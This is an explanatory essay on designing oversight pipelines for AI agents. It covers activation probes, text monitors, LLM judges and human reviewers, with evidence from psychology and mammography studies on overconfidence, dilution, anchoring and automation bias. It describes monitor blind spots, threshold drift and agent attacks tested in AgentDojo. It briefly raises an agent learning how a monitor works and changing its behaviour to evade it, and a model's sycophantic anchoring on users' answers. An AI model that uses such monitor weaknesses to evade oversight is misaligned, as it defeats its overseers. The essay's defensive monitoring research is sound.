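Developers who choose a monitor by AUROC may also pick the wrong one. In the refusal setting, Gao trained a probe to do well at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection with the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced detection from 72% to 57%. Gao had already looked at the test results before trying this, so the experiment only illustrates that AUROC and detection within a false-alarm budget can move in opposite directions.

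The study doesn't show how often activation monitors work in deployment. The first two settings reuse test sets whose earlier results Gao had seen. The planned tests of agents used one layer of one small model, one type of attack in AgentDojo, and one application in the web tasks. AgentDojo supplied 38 unsafe cases, but the plan required 40. The text-based monitors differed between settings, so the 26-point gain over a simple word-based monitor may be due more to that monitor than to activations.

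Gao didn't measure reviewers' time or the benefit of stopping an agent either. Extracting the activations added almost no overhead and no measurable delay for a single request, so even a small gain in detection could be worthwhile if it didn't bring many extra alarms.

### Why thresholds drift

A threshold keeps its false-alarm rate only while new harmless cases resemble those in the calibration set. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm budget produced rates of 19% for the probe and 20% for the other two monitors. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, there would have been about a 0.2% chance of a result as bad as the probe's. The test used different tasks from the calibration set, but the same agent and type of attack.

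An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a higher rate on some tasks. With the 5% budget, the text-based monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks in the messaging program Slack, where all of its false alarms occurred.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a larger shift for guardrails that compare the text of agents' messages. The researchers set thresholds that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. When the request templates and source formats were new, the same thresholds flagged 7.8% of the first model's harmless replies and 36% of the second's. The stricter threshold had reduced detection for the first model from 11 of 19 cases to one. Because the templates and formats changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

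Drift in a weak monitor can add an especially large number of false alarms because the weak monitor often produces most of them already. Under the "either" rule, doubling A's false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would add about 950 false alarms, while doubling B's from 5% to 10% would add about 4,950.

The company can notice this kind of drift without labelling any tasks. Since 99.9% of its tasks are harmless, B flags 5.04% of all tasks, which is almost the same as its 5% false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate rose to 10%, the change would be obvious within a few hundred tasks. A fall in B's detection rate from 40% to 20% would lower the share of flagged tasks by only 0.02 percentage points, so the company would need fresh harmful test cases to detect it.

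## Why more information can raise confidence without raising accuracy

Fixed rules often combine only some of the information in an oversight pipeline. After an alarm, a reviewer may have to weigh A's score, B's score, the transcript and some notes about the task without a formula. I. J. Good's proof that free information cannot hurt assumes that whoever weighs the information updates their beliefs correctly. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1960s, often by giving people increasing amounts of information about the same case and recording their accuracy and confidence.

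### Confidence grows faster than accuracy

In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and stated how confident they were. Each question had five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. The judges were right 26% of the time after the first instalment and 28% after the last, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

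Collins, in *Additional information*, describes a similar result for people who predict horse races. They were right 17% of the time whether they had 5 variables or 40. Their confidence was close to that with 5 variables, at 19%, but rose to over 30% with 40.

More information sometimes improves accuracy, but by less than people think. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) found this in three studies in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*. In one, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), college football experts predicted the winners of games from statistics such as average yards gained, without knowing which teams were playing. They began with six statistics per team and received six more at a time, up to 30. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 67% and their confidence from 68% to 79%, so the gap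 grew from 5 to 12 percentage points. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't account for their limited ability to use the extra information.

Extra information can also make people less accurate. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict professional basketball games from each team's win record and the halftime score. Half the participants also learned the teams' names. The names made basketball fans more confident but less accurate, because the fans relied less on the statistics and tended to back familiar teams against the odds. When they bet real money, fans who knew the names earned less and still believed the names had helped.

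The difficulty of Oskamp's questions may explain some of his judges' overconfidence. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, report that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. But difficulty doesn't explain why the judges' confidence rose by 20 points, because the questions stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed. Extra information has sometimes reduced overconfidence when people estimate quantities as ranges, because it led them to give wider ranges and better estimates.

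In the early 1990s, an American racing newspaper began to print a speed figure for each horse. The figure helped predict winners, according to *Betting on Knowledge*, from the Foster School of Business. But bettors responded by betting more, so they lost more, mainly at weekends, when casual visitors came to the track. The effect faded after about two years, perhaps because bettors learned from their losses.

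The losses arose because bettors compete with one another and the track keeps a share of every bet, neither of which applies to reviewing alarms. Reviewers' confidence could still grow in the same way, and they may take longer to correct it because they may never learn that an alarm they dismissed was correct, whereas bettors learn the result within minutes.

### Two flags from one piece of evidence

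People can also become more confident because they count the same evidence twice. In experiments, participants were as confident in a conclusion when several reports had drawn it from a single source as when it rested on several independent sources. This happened even right after they had said that independent sources made a conclusion more believable.

In the company's case, a second flag from B raises the chance that a task is harmful from 6.5% to 36% if the monitors' errors are independent, but leaves it at 6.5% if B is only a noisy copy of A. If B is a copy and a reviewer assumes independence, the reviewer would expect about one in three of the tasks with two flags to be harmful, when the true figure is one in 15. If the company stopped every run that both monitors flagged, it would then interrupt about 550 harmless tasks instead of the 50 it expected.

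The reviewer can't detect this from a single alarm, so someone has to measure the overlap beforehand and give the reviewer the combined probability.

People also misjudge the strength of a single signal. In experiments with signals of known reliability, participants reacted too little to strong signals and too much to very weak ones, which they treated as about twice as strong as they were. They overreacted to signals that would be right less than 60% of the time if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Under that condition, B's flag would be right 89% of the time, so it counts as strong. But a monitor that flags 6% of harmful tasks and 5% of harmless ones would be right only 55% of the time, and a reviewer might well overreact to its flags. Both mistakes make good and poor evidence seem more alike than they are, which pushes a reviewer towards weighting all monitors equally.

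### When irrelevant facts weaken good evidence

In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described what they called the dilution effect. People who predicted someone's behaviour from a relevant fact made less extreme predictions when they also received irrelevant facts. The extra facts should have made no difference, but they weakened the effect of the relevant one.

In an earlier experiment by James Shanteau, from 1975, participants' estimates can be compared with the exact right answer. Participants knew that box A held 70% white beads and 30% red ones, and that box B held the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each bead back, and participants estimated the chance that the beads came from box A. The odds of box A start even. Each white bead multiplies them by 7/3 and each red bead multiplies them by 3/7, so one white and one red bead together leave the odds unchanged.

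| Beads drawn so far | Correct chance of box A | Participants' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84% | 69% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 84% | 64% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 84% | 61% |

The first estimate was already too cautious, which fits the underreaction to strong signals. Later estimates fell as the share of white beads fell from 100% to 75% and then 67%. The participants seem to have averaged the evidence when they should have added it up.

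A reviewer who does the same with monitors would introduce the same error as the plain average described earlier. If A's score is very high and B's is in the middle, B's score may not be evidence either way, but it would still make the session look less suspicious to the reviewer.

Dilution is compatible with the findings on confidence. It makes people's estimates more moderate, but someone can give a more moderate estimate and feel surer that it is right. For example, a reviewer who has read 20 pages of routine log entries may conclude that a session is only slightly suspicious and also feel that they have examined it thoroughly.

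Dilution is less dependable than early studies implied. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) gave 796 people information about a student that pointed to high or low university grades. Some participants also read irrelevant facts, such as that the student described himself as cheerful, but these did not make the predictions more moderate. The researchers preregistered their plan and used a larger sample and a stronger manipulation than earlier studies, so their result deserves considerable weight.

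The results may be mixed because the effect depends on which irrelevant facts people receive. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, conclude from two experiments that such facts change how well a person seems to fit a category. Untypical facts weaken the prediction based on that category, while typical ones can strengthen it. A harmless agent that uses a well-known hacking tool might then look too suspicious, and an agent that writes tidy comments while it switches off an access control might not look suspicious enough.

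*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to conversational norms, which lead people to assume that what others tell them is relevant. A reviewer may likewise assume that B's score is shown because it is relevant. If so, telling reviewers how uninformative the score is could reduce the effect, though leaving it out would be more reliable.

### An interview that made predictions worse

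*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested whether people predict better with or without an additional source of weak information. In the first of its three studies, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. The interviewers also received the student's earlier grade average, which the researchers told them was the best statistical predictor available. Most of them then predicted the grade average of a student they had not interviewed.

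Predictions made after an interview had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual grades, compared with 0.61 for predictions made without one. If the interviewers had used the earlier average as their prediction, the correlation would have been 0.65.

The interviewers did not notice that the interviews were unhelpful. In one version of the study, they could ask only questions with two possible answers, and halfway through, the interviewee secretly began choosing answers by a rule based on the first letters of the last two words in each question. The interviewers still made sense of these answers and rated the information's usefulness 3.3 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.0 when the interviewee answered truthfully, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their predictions were also no worse, which suggests that the truthful answers hadn't helped them.

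The evidence that interviews reduce accuracy is limited. The first study used only five interviewees and seven semester averages, so a few unusual semesters could have strongly affected the correlations. In the second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews with eight new interviewees. Their predictions correlated 0.28 with actual grades, compared with 0.26 without an interview, so the recordings made little difference. Earlier grade averages also predicted grades less well than in the first study, with a correlation of 0.37, so there was less good information for the interviews to dilute. When Dana and colleagues combined the two studies, access to an interview still reduced accuracy significantly.

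Neither study found a clear benefit, but people expected one. In the third study, Dana and colleagues described the experiment to 169 students and asked which kind of interview would help them predict most accurately. Fifty-seven percent preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

Without the comparison group, the interviews would have looked useful. Dana and colleagues point out that 0.31 compares well with the correlations reported for unstructured job interviews. A developer who tests only reviewers who see B's score could be misled in the same way, since the reviewers' success may come entirely from A.

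A weak score can have a similar effect on professionals. Scientific American describes a study by Kausel and colleagues in which hiring managers chose between two candidates at a time, all based on real airline employees. Every manager saw the candidates' intelligence and conscientiousness test scores, and those who also saw interview scores made worse choices. This study is closer to an oversight pipeline than the student interviews are, because the managers received the extra information as a finished score.

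### The same data in a formula and in an expert's head

If people use extra information badly, a company could collect all of it and let a formula do the combining. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, compared the two approaches across 17 studies with 25 samples of workers and students. In each study, a formula and human experts had used largely the same information, such as test results and interviews, to predict the same outcome. The formulas never had information that the experts lacked, while the experts sometimes had more. The average correlations with the outcomes were:

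| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's lead over the experts is large for job performance and almost absent in the last row, where the experts' figure comes from only 161 students. For two of the outcomes, the strictest correction for overfitting removed the lead but did not reverse it. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas in health and psychology were about 10% more accurate than people on average, and substantially better in 33–47% of studies. In the remaining studies, the two were close or people did better.

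Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with the lens model, a standard way to analyse judgments based on several cues. It divides an expert's accuracy into parts:

r = G × R(e) × R(s) + C × √(1 − R(e)²) × √(1 − R(s)²)

Here r is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcome, and R(e) is the correlation the best formula achieves with the same cues. To find the expert's usual weights, researchers fit a second formula to the expert's judgments. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it measures how good the expert's usual weights are. R(s) measures how consistently the expert applies those weights. C reflects any insight the expert has that the formulas don't capture. According to Kuncel and colleagues, C is typically zero or very small, which leaves only the first term.

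Suppose the best formula reaches 0.44, and an expert scores 0.8 on both G and R(s). The expert's correlation is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.44, or 0.28, the same as the experts' average for job performance. An expert with fairly good weights and fairly good consistency therefore loses more than a third of the formula's correlation. A formula that applied this expert's usual weights in every case would reach 0.35. This is why a formula that imitates an expert tends to predict better than the expert.

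Companies can use this result even when they have too few harmful cases to estimate the best weights. Kuncel and colleagues suggest having several experts choose the weights together and applying them with a formula. Reviewers could agree once on how much B's score should count, instead of deciding again for each alarm.

Experts sometimes gain from seeing more information. In one sample that Kuncel and colleagues included, faculty members' ratings of 38 students correlated at 0.74 with later results, compared with 0.54 for the formula. An expert may also know a rare fact that makes the formula irrelevant. In Paul Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg. Meehl answered that if people were good at spotting such facts, they would be more accurate than formulas overall, which they usually aren't.

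Dana and colleagues object that this answer treats all errors as equally important. A reviewer who spots a few disastrous cases could be worth having despite making more mistakes on ordinary ones. This objection is stronger in AI oversight than in hiring, because a missed attack may do far more harm than hundreds of needless reviews. It is a reason to let reviewers look for unusual facts, but they don't have to combine those facts with the other evidence themselves. Kuncel and colleagues note that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. A reviewer could therefore check whether the system's owner had allowed the agent to use the administrator's password, and the formula would combine the yes or no answer with the scores of A and B.

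Formulas may also have less of an advantage in oversight than in hiring. Kuncel and colleagues argue that a weighted sum keeps working when circumstances change, unless a weight should switch from positive to negative, which they say nobody has observed in hiring. But an agent that learns how a monitor works might change its behaviour until a high score no longer indicates harm. A reviewer who reads the transcript might notice this, while a fixed formula would keep applying the old weights.

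### Language models as judges

A language model that reads a transcript and other monitors' scores before giving a verdict has the same task as a human reviewer, and irrelevant text can affect it too. In 2023, Shi and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant sentence to school math problems made the language models of the time much less accurate. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped, which resembles the conversational explanation for dilution in people. Those models were far weaker than current ones, and solving a math problem differs from judging an agent.

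Monitors built on language models have often done better when they received less of an agent's transcript. But access to the agent's reasoning helped OpenAI's monitors a lot, so a monitor still needs the relevant part of that reasoning.

Dilution is only one possible reason why extra text could make a monitor worse. The text might also contain an excuse that leads the monitor to rate a harmful action as safe, or it might be so long that the monitor misses the one command that matters. Cutting routine log entries would help with dilution and missed commands, but not with an excuse in the remaining text. To identify the problem, developers could replace the agent's explanations with neutral text of the same length. If detection improves, the explanations were misleading the monitor. If it stays the same, length or irrelevant detail is the more likely cause.

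Overconfidence is easier to correct in a language model than in a person. Suppose adding B's score to the prompt makes a judge raise its own score by 0.1 on every task. At a fixed threshold, the judge would produce more false alarms. But the tasks would stay in the same order, so developers could raise the threshold by 0.1 and get the same decisions as before. This doesn't work if B's score raises the judge's scores more for some harmless tasks than for harmful ones, because the judge then ranks the tasks less accurately, and changing the threshold can't fix the ranking.

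Developers can also repeat a judgment under identical conditions, which is difficult with people because they remember the case. Developers can run the same judge on the same tasks with and without B's score and compare detection at the same false-alarm rate. If the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, averaging several runs makes them more consistent, much as a formula does for a human expert, but it doesn't remove errors that the judge makes every time.

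If the judge does worse with B's score in the prompt, B may still be useful. The developers can keep the score out of the prompt and combine it with the judge's verdict in a weighted sum, as Anthropic's production system does with its probe's score.

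## How a displayed flag changes the reviewer's judgment

A reviewer who opens an alarm may see the monitors' scores before reading the transcript, and those scores could anchor the reviewer's judgment. Anchoring is the tendency for a judgment to stay close to a value seen first, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

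A monitor's score is better evidence than a number from a wheel of fortune, so a reviewer should adjust their judgment somewhat towards it. But they may adjust too far, or search the transcript less carefully because of the score. Anchoring can therefore give a weak signal too much influence, whereas dilution lets a weak signal reduce the influence of a strong one.

### Following wrong flags and overlooking unflagged harm

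Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a reviewer to stop a harmless run because a monitor flagged it (an error of commission) or to overlook a harmful command because no monitor flagged it (an error of omission).

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap may come from correct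 suggestions improving accuracy, and systems in clinical use are wrong much less often.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared readings of brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged 63% unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers judged 63% unremarkable both times. People also follow wrong advice from other people. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

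Some evidence on errors of omission comes from an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the AI's support but only 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

Both errors can make a pipeline worse without changing which tasks raise an alarm. Suppose that in the company's case only A can raise alarms, and B's result appears on the reviewers' screen as extra information. If the monitors' errors are independent, B flags 28 of the 70 harmful tasks that A detects and misses the other 42. Reviewers who see only A's flag might recognise 90% of the 70 as harmful, or 63 tasks. Reviewers who also see B's result might recognise 95% of the 28 but only 75% of the 42, for a total of about 58.

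B's silence lowers the chance that a task is harmful only from 6.5% to 4.2%, which doesn't justify such a large change. B flags 28 harmful tasks and is silent on 42, so each percentage point drop in reviewers' catch rate on the 42 cancels a gain of 1.5 points on the 28. Reviewers can gain at most 10 points on the 28, so they do worse overall if they lose more than 7 points on the 42.

### Computer marks on mammograms

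Radiologists have worked with displayed flags for more than 25 years. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. American regulators approved the software in 1998, after promising results on selected images.

Records from 43 American facilities show what happened in ordinary practice. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002, with these results:

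| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The rise in the detection rate could be due to chance, because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. Even if the rise was real, it was 3.6 percentage points, against a rise of 3.0 points in false alarms. The extra callbacks therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, compared with 1 for calling back more women at random.

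According to NEJM Clinician, a larger analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres up to 2006 found less harm from computer-aided detection (CAD). At centres that adopted CAD, the false-alarm rate rose from 8.1% to 8.6%, and the detection rate did not change.

Marks from detection software seem to have lowered radiologists' threshold for calling women back, whether or not the women had cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer the original screening had missed. The software marked something on 82% of the cancer-free cases. With its marks, the radiologists detected 42% of cancers instead of 32%, but called back 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. All 19 radiologists called back more women when they saw the marks.

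Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, tested later software by comparing about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 to 130,000 read without it. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. Their false-alarm rates were 8.4% with CAD and 8.6% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the result, so inexperience can't explain the lack of benefit.

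The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without computer-aided detection (CAD) had a detection rate of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that radiologists are more likely to overlook a visible cancer if the software hasn't marked it. They also warn against reading too much into this subgroup. The radiologists were not assigned to CAD at random, and they typically used it for more than 90% of their mammograms, so the comparison includes fairly few readings without it.

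Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic view, CAD would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while producing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist would have to dismiss nearly all of the marks and still take the one useful mark seriously.

### Why newer screening trials found a benefit

Recent trials of AI in breast screening suggest the opposite. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

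Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). This difference could be due to chance, but these rates make it unlikely that the AI-supported procedure missed many more dangerous cancers. AI support also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

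Results from Germany are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and callbacks were slightly less frequent with AI. PRAIM was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

One reason for the change is that the software is much better. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system working alone detected 54% of cancers, including those that appeared years later, while the first radiologist to read the images detected 44%. Its false-alarm rate was 5.7%, slightly higher than the radiologist's 4.8%. The old software had marked most healthy women's mammograms.

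MASAI also differed from the CAD studies in using the AI score to decide how many radiologists read each examination. It was a randomised trial comparing AI support with two readers, while the CAD studies observed facilities and radiologists that had chosen to use the software. Because MASAI introduced better software, routing and displayed marks together, it can't show whether displaying the marks helped. The gain could have come from the routing instead.

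B is more like the old software than the new. If it ran on all of the company's tasks, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct, so reviewers would have to dismiss almost all of them.

### Advice that overlaps with the reader's own evidence

Good advice can also fail to help if people combine it badly with what they already know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without patient information that the AI lacked. The patient information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

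The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own information, even though both came largely from the same image. The correct way to combine a flag with one's own reading is

updated odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the flag × likelihood ratio of the reading, given the flag

The last ratio compares harmful and harmless cases that the monitor flagged. A reader who assumes independence from the monitor uses the ratio for all cases instead. That ratio is usually too high if the reader and the monitor react to the same evidence.

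Suppose a reviewer at the company finds 60% of all harmful tasks suspicious and 10% of all harmless ones, a ratio of 6. If the reviewer finds a task that A flagged suspicious and applies this ratio, the estimated chance of harm rises from 6.5% to 30%. But the reviewer and A may both be reacting to the same password in the transcript. If, among the tasks A flagged, the reviewer finds 80% of the harmful ones and 40% of the harmless ones suspicious, the right ratio is 2 and the chance of harm is only 12%.

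Radiologists underweighted AI advice in one experiment and made errors by following it in another, but the two findings are compatible. Someone who gives a flag half the weight it deserves will still shift toward the wrong answer when the flag is wrong. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had also first seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which may have raised their trust. Anyone who uses imperfect advice will make some errors because of it, so its value depends on whether they do better with it across all cases.

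Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is best to have either a radiologist or the AI decide each case alone, and only rarely a radiologist with the AI's help.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reached a similar result for many kinds of task in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Combinations tended to fall short on decision tasks, such as classifying an image, and did better on tasks that involved creating something.

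When people were more accurate than the AI, however, the combination tended to outperform both. This is encouraging for a weak monitor that advises a more accurate reviewer. But the finding comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways, so it doesn't show that people use advice better because the adviser is weaker. The reviewer also needs a way to recognise when B is right, and B's flag alone doesn't explain its verdict.

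### When doctors see wrong advice from a language model

A monitor built on a language model can give reasons for its verdicts, which can make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three cases.

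Doctors in the group with these errors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91%. Reading a wrong suggestion probably had a larger effect than these differences in averages, because half the cases contained no deliberate error and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model.

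The course did not prevent the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced them. It also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did measure their accuracy without advice. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, while wrong advice made them considerably less accurate than they were alone.

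Doctors can also gain little from a model that is usually right. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. Sánchez suggests that a mark on an image is easy to check, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, a monitor should help a reviewer more by pointing to the command that switched off an access control than by giving a paragraph about the agent's intentions.

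### When a score changes what people consider too risky

A displayed score can affect both the estimate of risk and the decision based on it. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people online to estimate how likely defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again if released. Some participants also saw a risk score, but their predictions were still less accurate than the score.

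To measure how far a score moved people, Green and Chen calculated

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

where c is the average estimate of people who didn't see the score, t is the average estimate of those who did, and r is the score. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. If people estimate 30% without the score and 40% with it, and the score is 50%, its influence is 0.5. When the score suggested a higher risk, it influenced participants about 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. An average influence can therefore conceal large differences between groups of cases.

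A later experiment measured people's risk predictions separately from their decisions. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had 2,140 people decide whether to release defendants or approve government loans for home improvements. Seeing an algorithm's risk scores made participants' predictions more accurate, but also changed the decisions they made at a given level of perceived risk. They became more cautious about loans at every risk level, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. Their decisions about defendants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

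All of these participants were laypeople, so the size of the effect among trained reviewers is unknown. The effect would matter for oversight because a reviewer's cut-off implies how much worse a missed harm is than a needless stop. Stopping an agent when the chance of harm is above 20% makes sense if a missed harm is four times as bad. A cut-off of 10% implies that it is nine times as bad. If displayed flags moved reviewers from the first cut-off to the second, the company would interrupt its agents more often without anyone having decided that it should. Testing only whether B makes reviewers' estimates more accurate would not detect this shift.

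### Which opinion comes first

Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the flag might reduce anchoring. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared showing an AI's analysis before and after doctors gave their own answers, in a randomised trial with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis of each case before answering. The other answered first, then saw the AI's analysis with a comparison of the two opinions, and could revise their answers.

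The second group scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. The group that saw it first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, by about 9 percentage points.

The doctors gained by moving towards the AI's answers because the AI alone scored 87%, so their results don't mean that a monitor's flag should come first. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing an AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first seems to reduce the weight people give to advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. That would waste a strong monitor's evidence, but it may be useful with a weak one.

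The company's reviewers know that A flagged a session, because they only see sessions that A flagged. But the company could hide B's flag until reviewers have recorded their estimate of how likely harm is. Comparing their estimates before and after they see the flag would also show how much it influences them. Reviewers would still need a reason to take B's result seriously when it conflicts with their estimate. In Everett and colleagues' trial, seeing the AI's analysis after giving their own raised participants' scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

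AI reviewers can also anchor on an earlier opinion. The AI in this trial had explicit instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues checked whether it did in a random sample of 58 cases. When the AI had received the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had not, its list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

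Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with their users, which training on human ratings can encourage. The analysis was exploratory and used a model that is now old. It also concerns a person's opinion, and an AI reviewer might respond differently to another model's score.

Developers can test how B's flag affects an AI reviewer by giving it the same transcripts with a flag from B, with a statement that B raised no flag, and with no mention of B. Some change is justified. In the company's case, B's likelihood ratio is 8 for a flag and 0.63 for no flag. If B's evidence is independent of the transcript, switching from no flag to a flag should multiply the reviewer's odds of harm by about 13. If the two overlap, the change should usually be smaller. A reviewer whose odds change by a factor of 100 gives B far too much weight. Telling the model to ignore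 the flag may not be enough, as the doctors' trial shows, so it is safer to keep the flag out of the prompt.

### Keeping the flag out of sight

A monitor can also contribute when reviewers don't see its verdict. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the examination went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement did better than two radiologists alone. It protects the first readings from both kinds of automation bias, although the people at the conference could still anchor on what they learn about the AI's result.

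The company could use B in the same way on A's alarms. Suppose the first reviewers don't see B's flag and recognise 90% of harmful tasks. They miss about three of the 28 harmful tasks that B also flagged and about four of the 42 that B didn't. The company could then send every session that B flagged and the first reviewer dismissed to a second reviewer. This would take at most 78 extra reviews and might catch the three missed tasks. To catch the other four, second reviewers might have to read more than 900 sessions.

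The second reviewers might guess that B flagged the sessions they receive. Mixing in some sessions that B didn't flag would make this harder to guess, but each one requires another review.

If the company wants to display B's flag, it could show the likelihood ratio beside it, or the combined chance of harm from both monitors. This might keep reviewers from giving a monitor too much or too little weight in general. But neither number would account for the overlap between the flag and the reviewer's own reading, which the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study ignored. None of the trials described here tested such a display, so there is little reason to expect it to work as well as hiding the flag.

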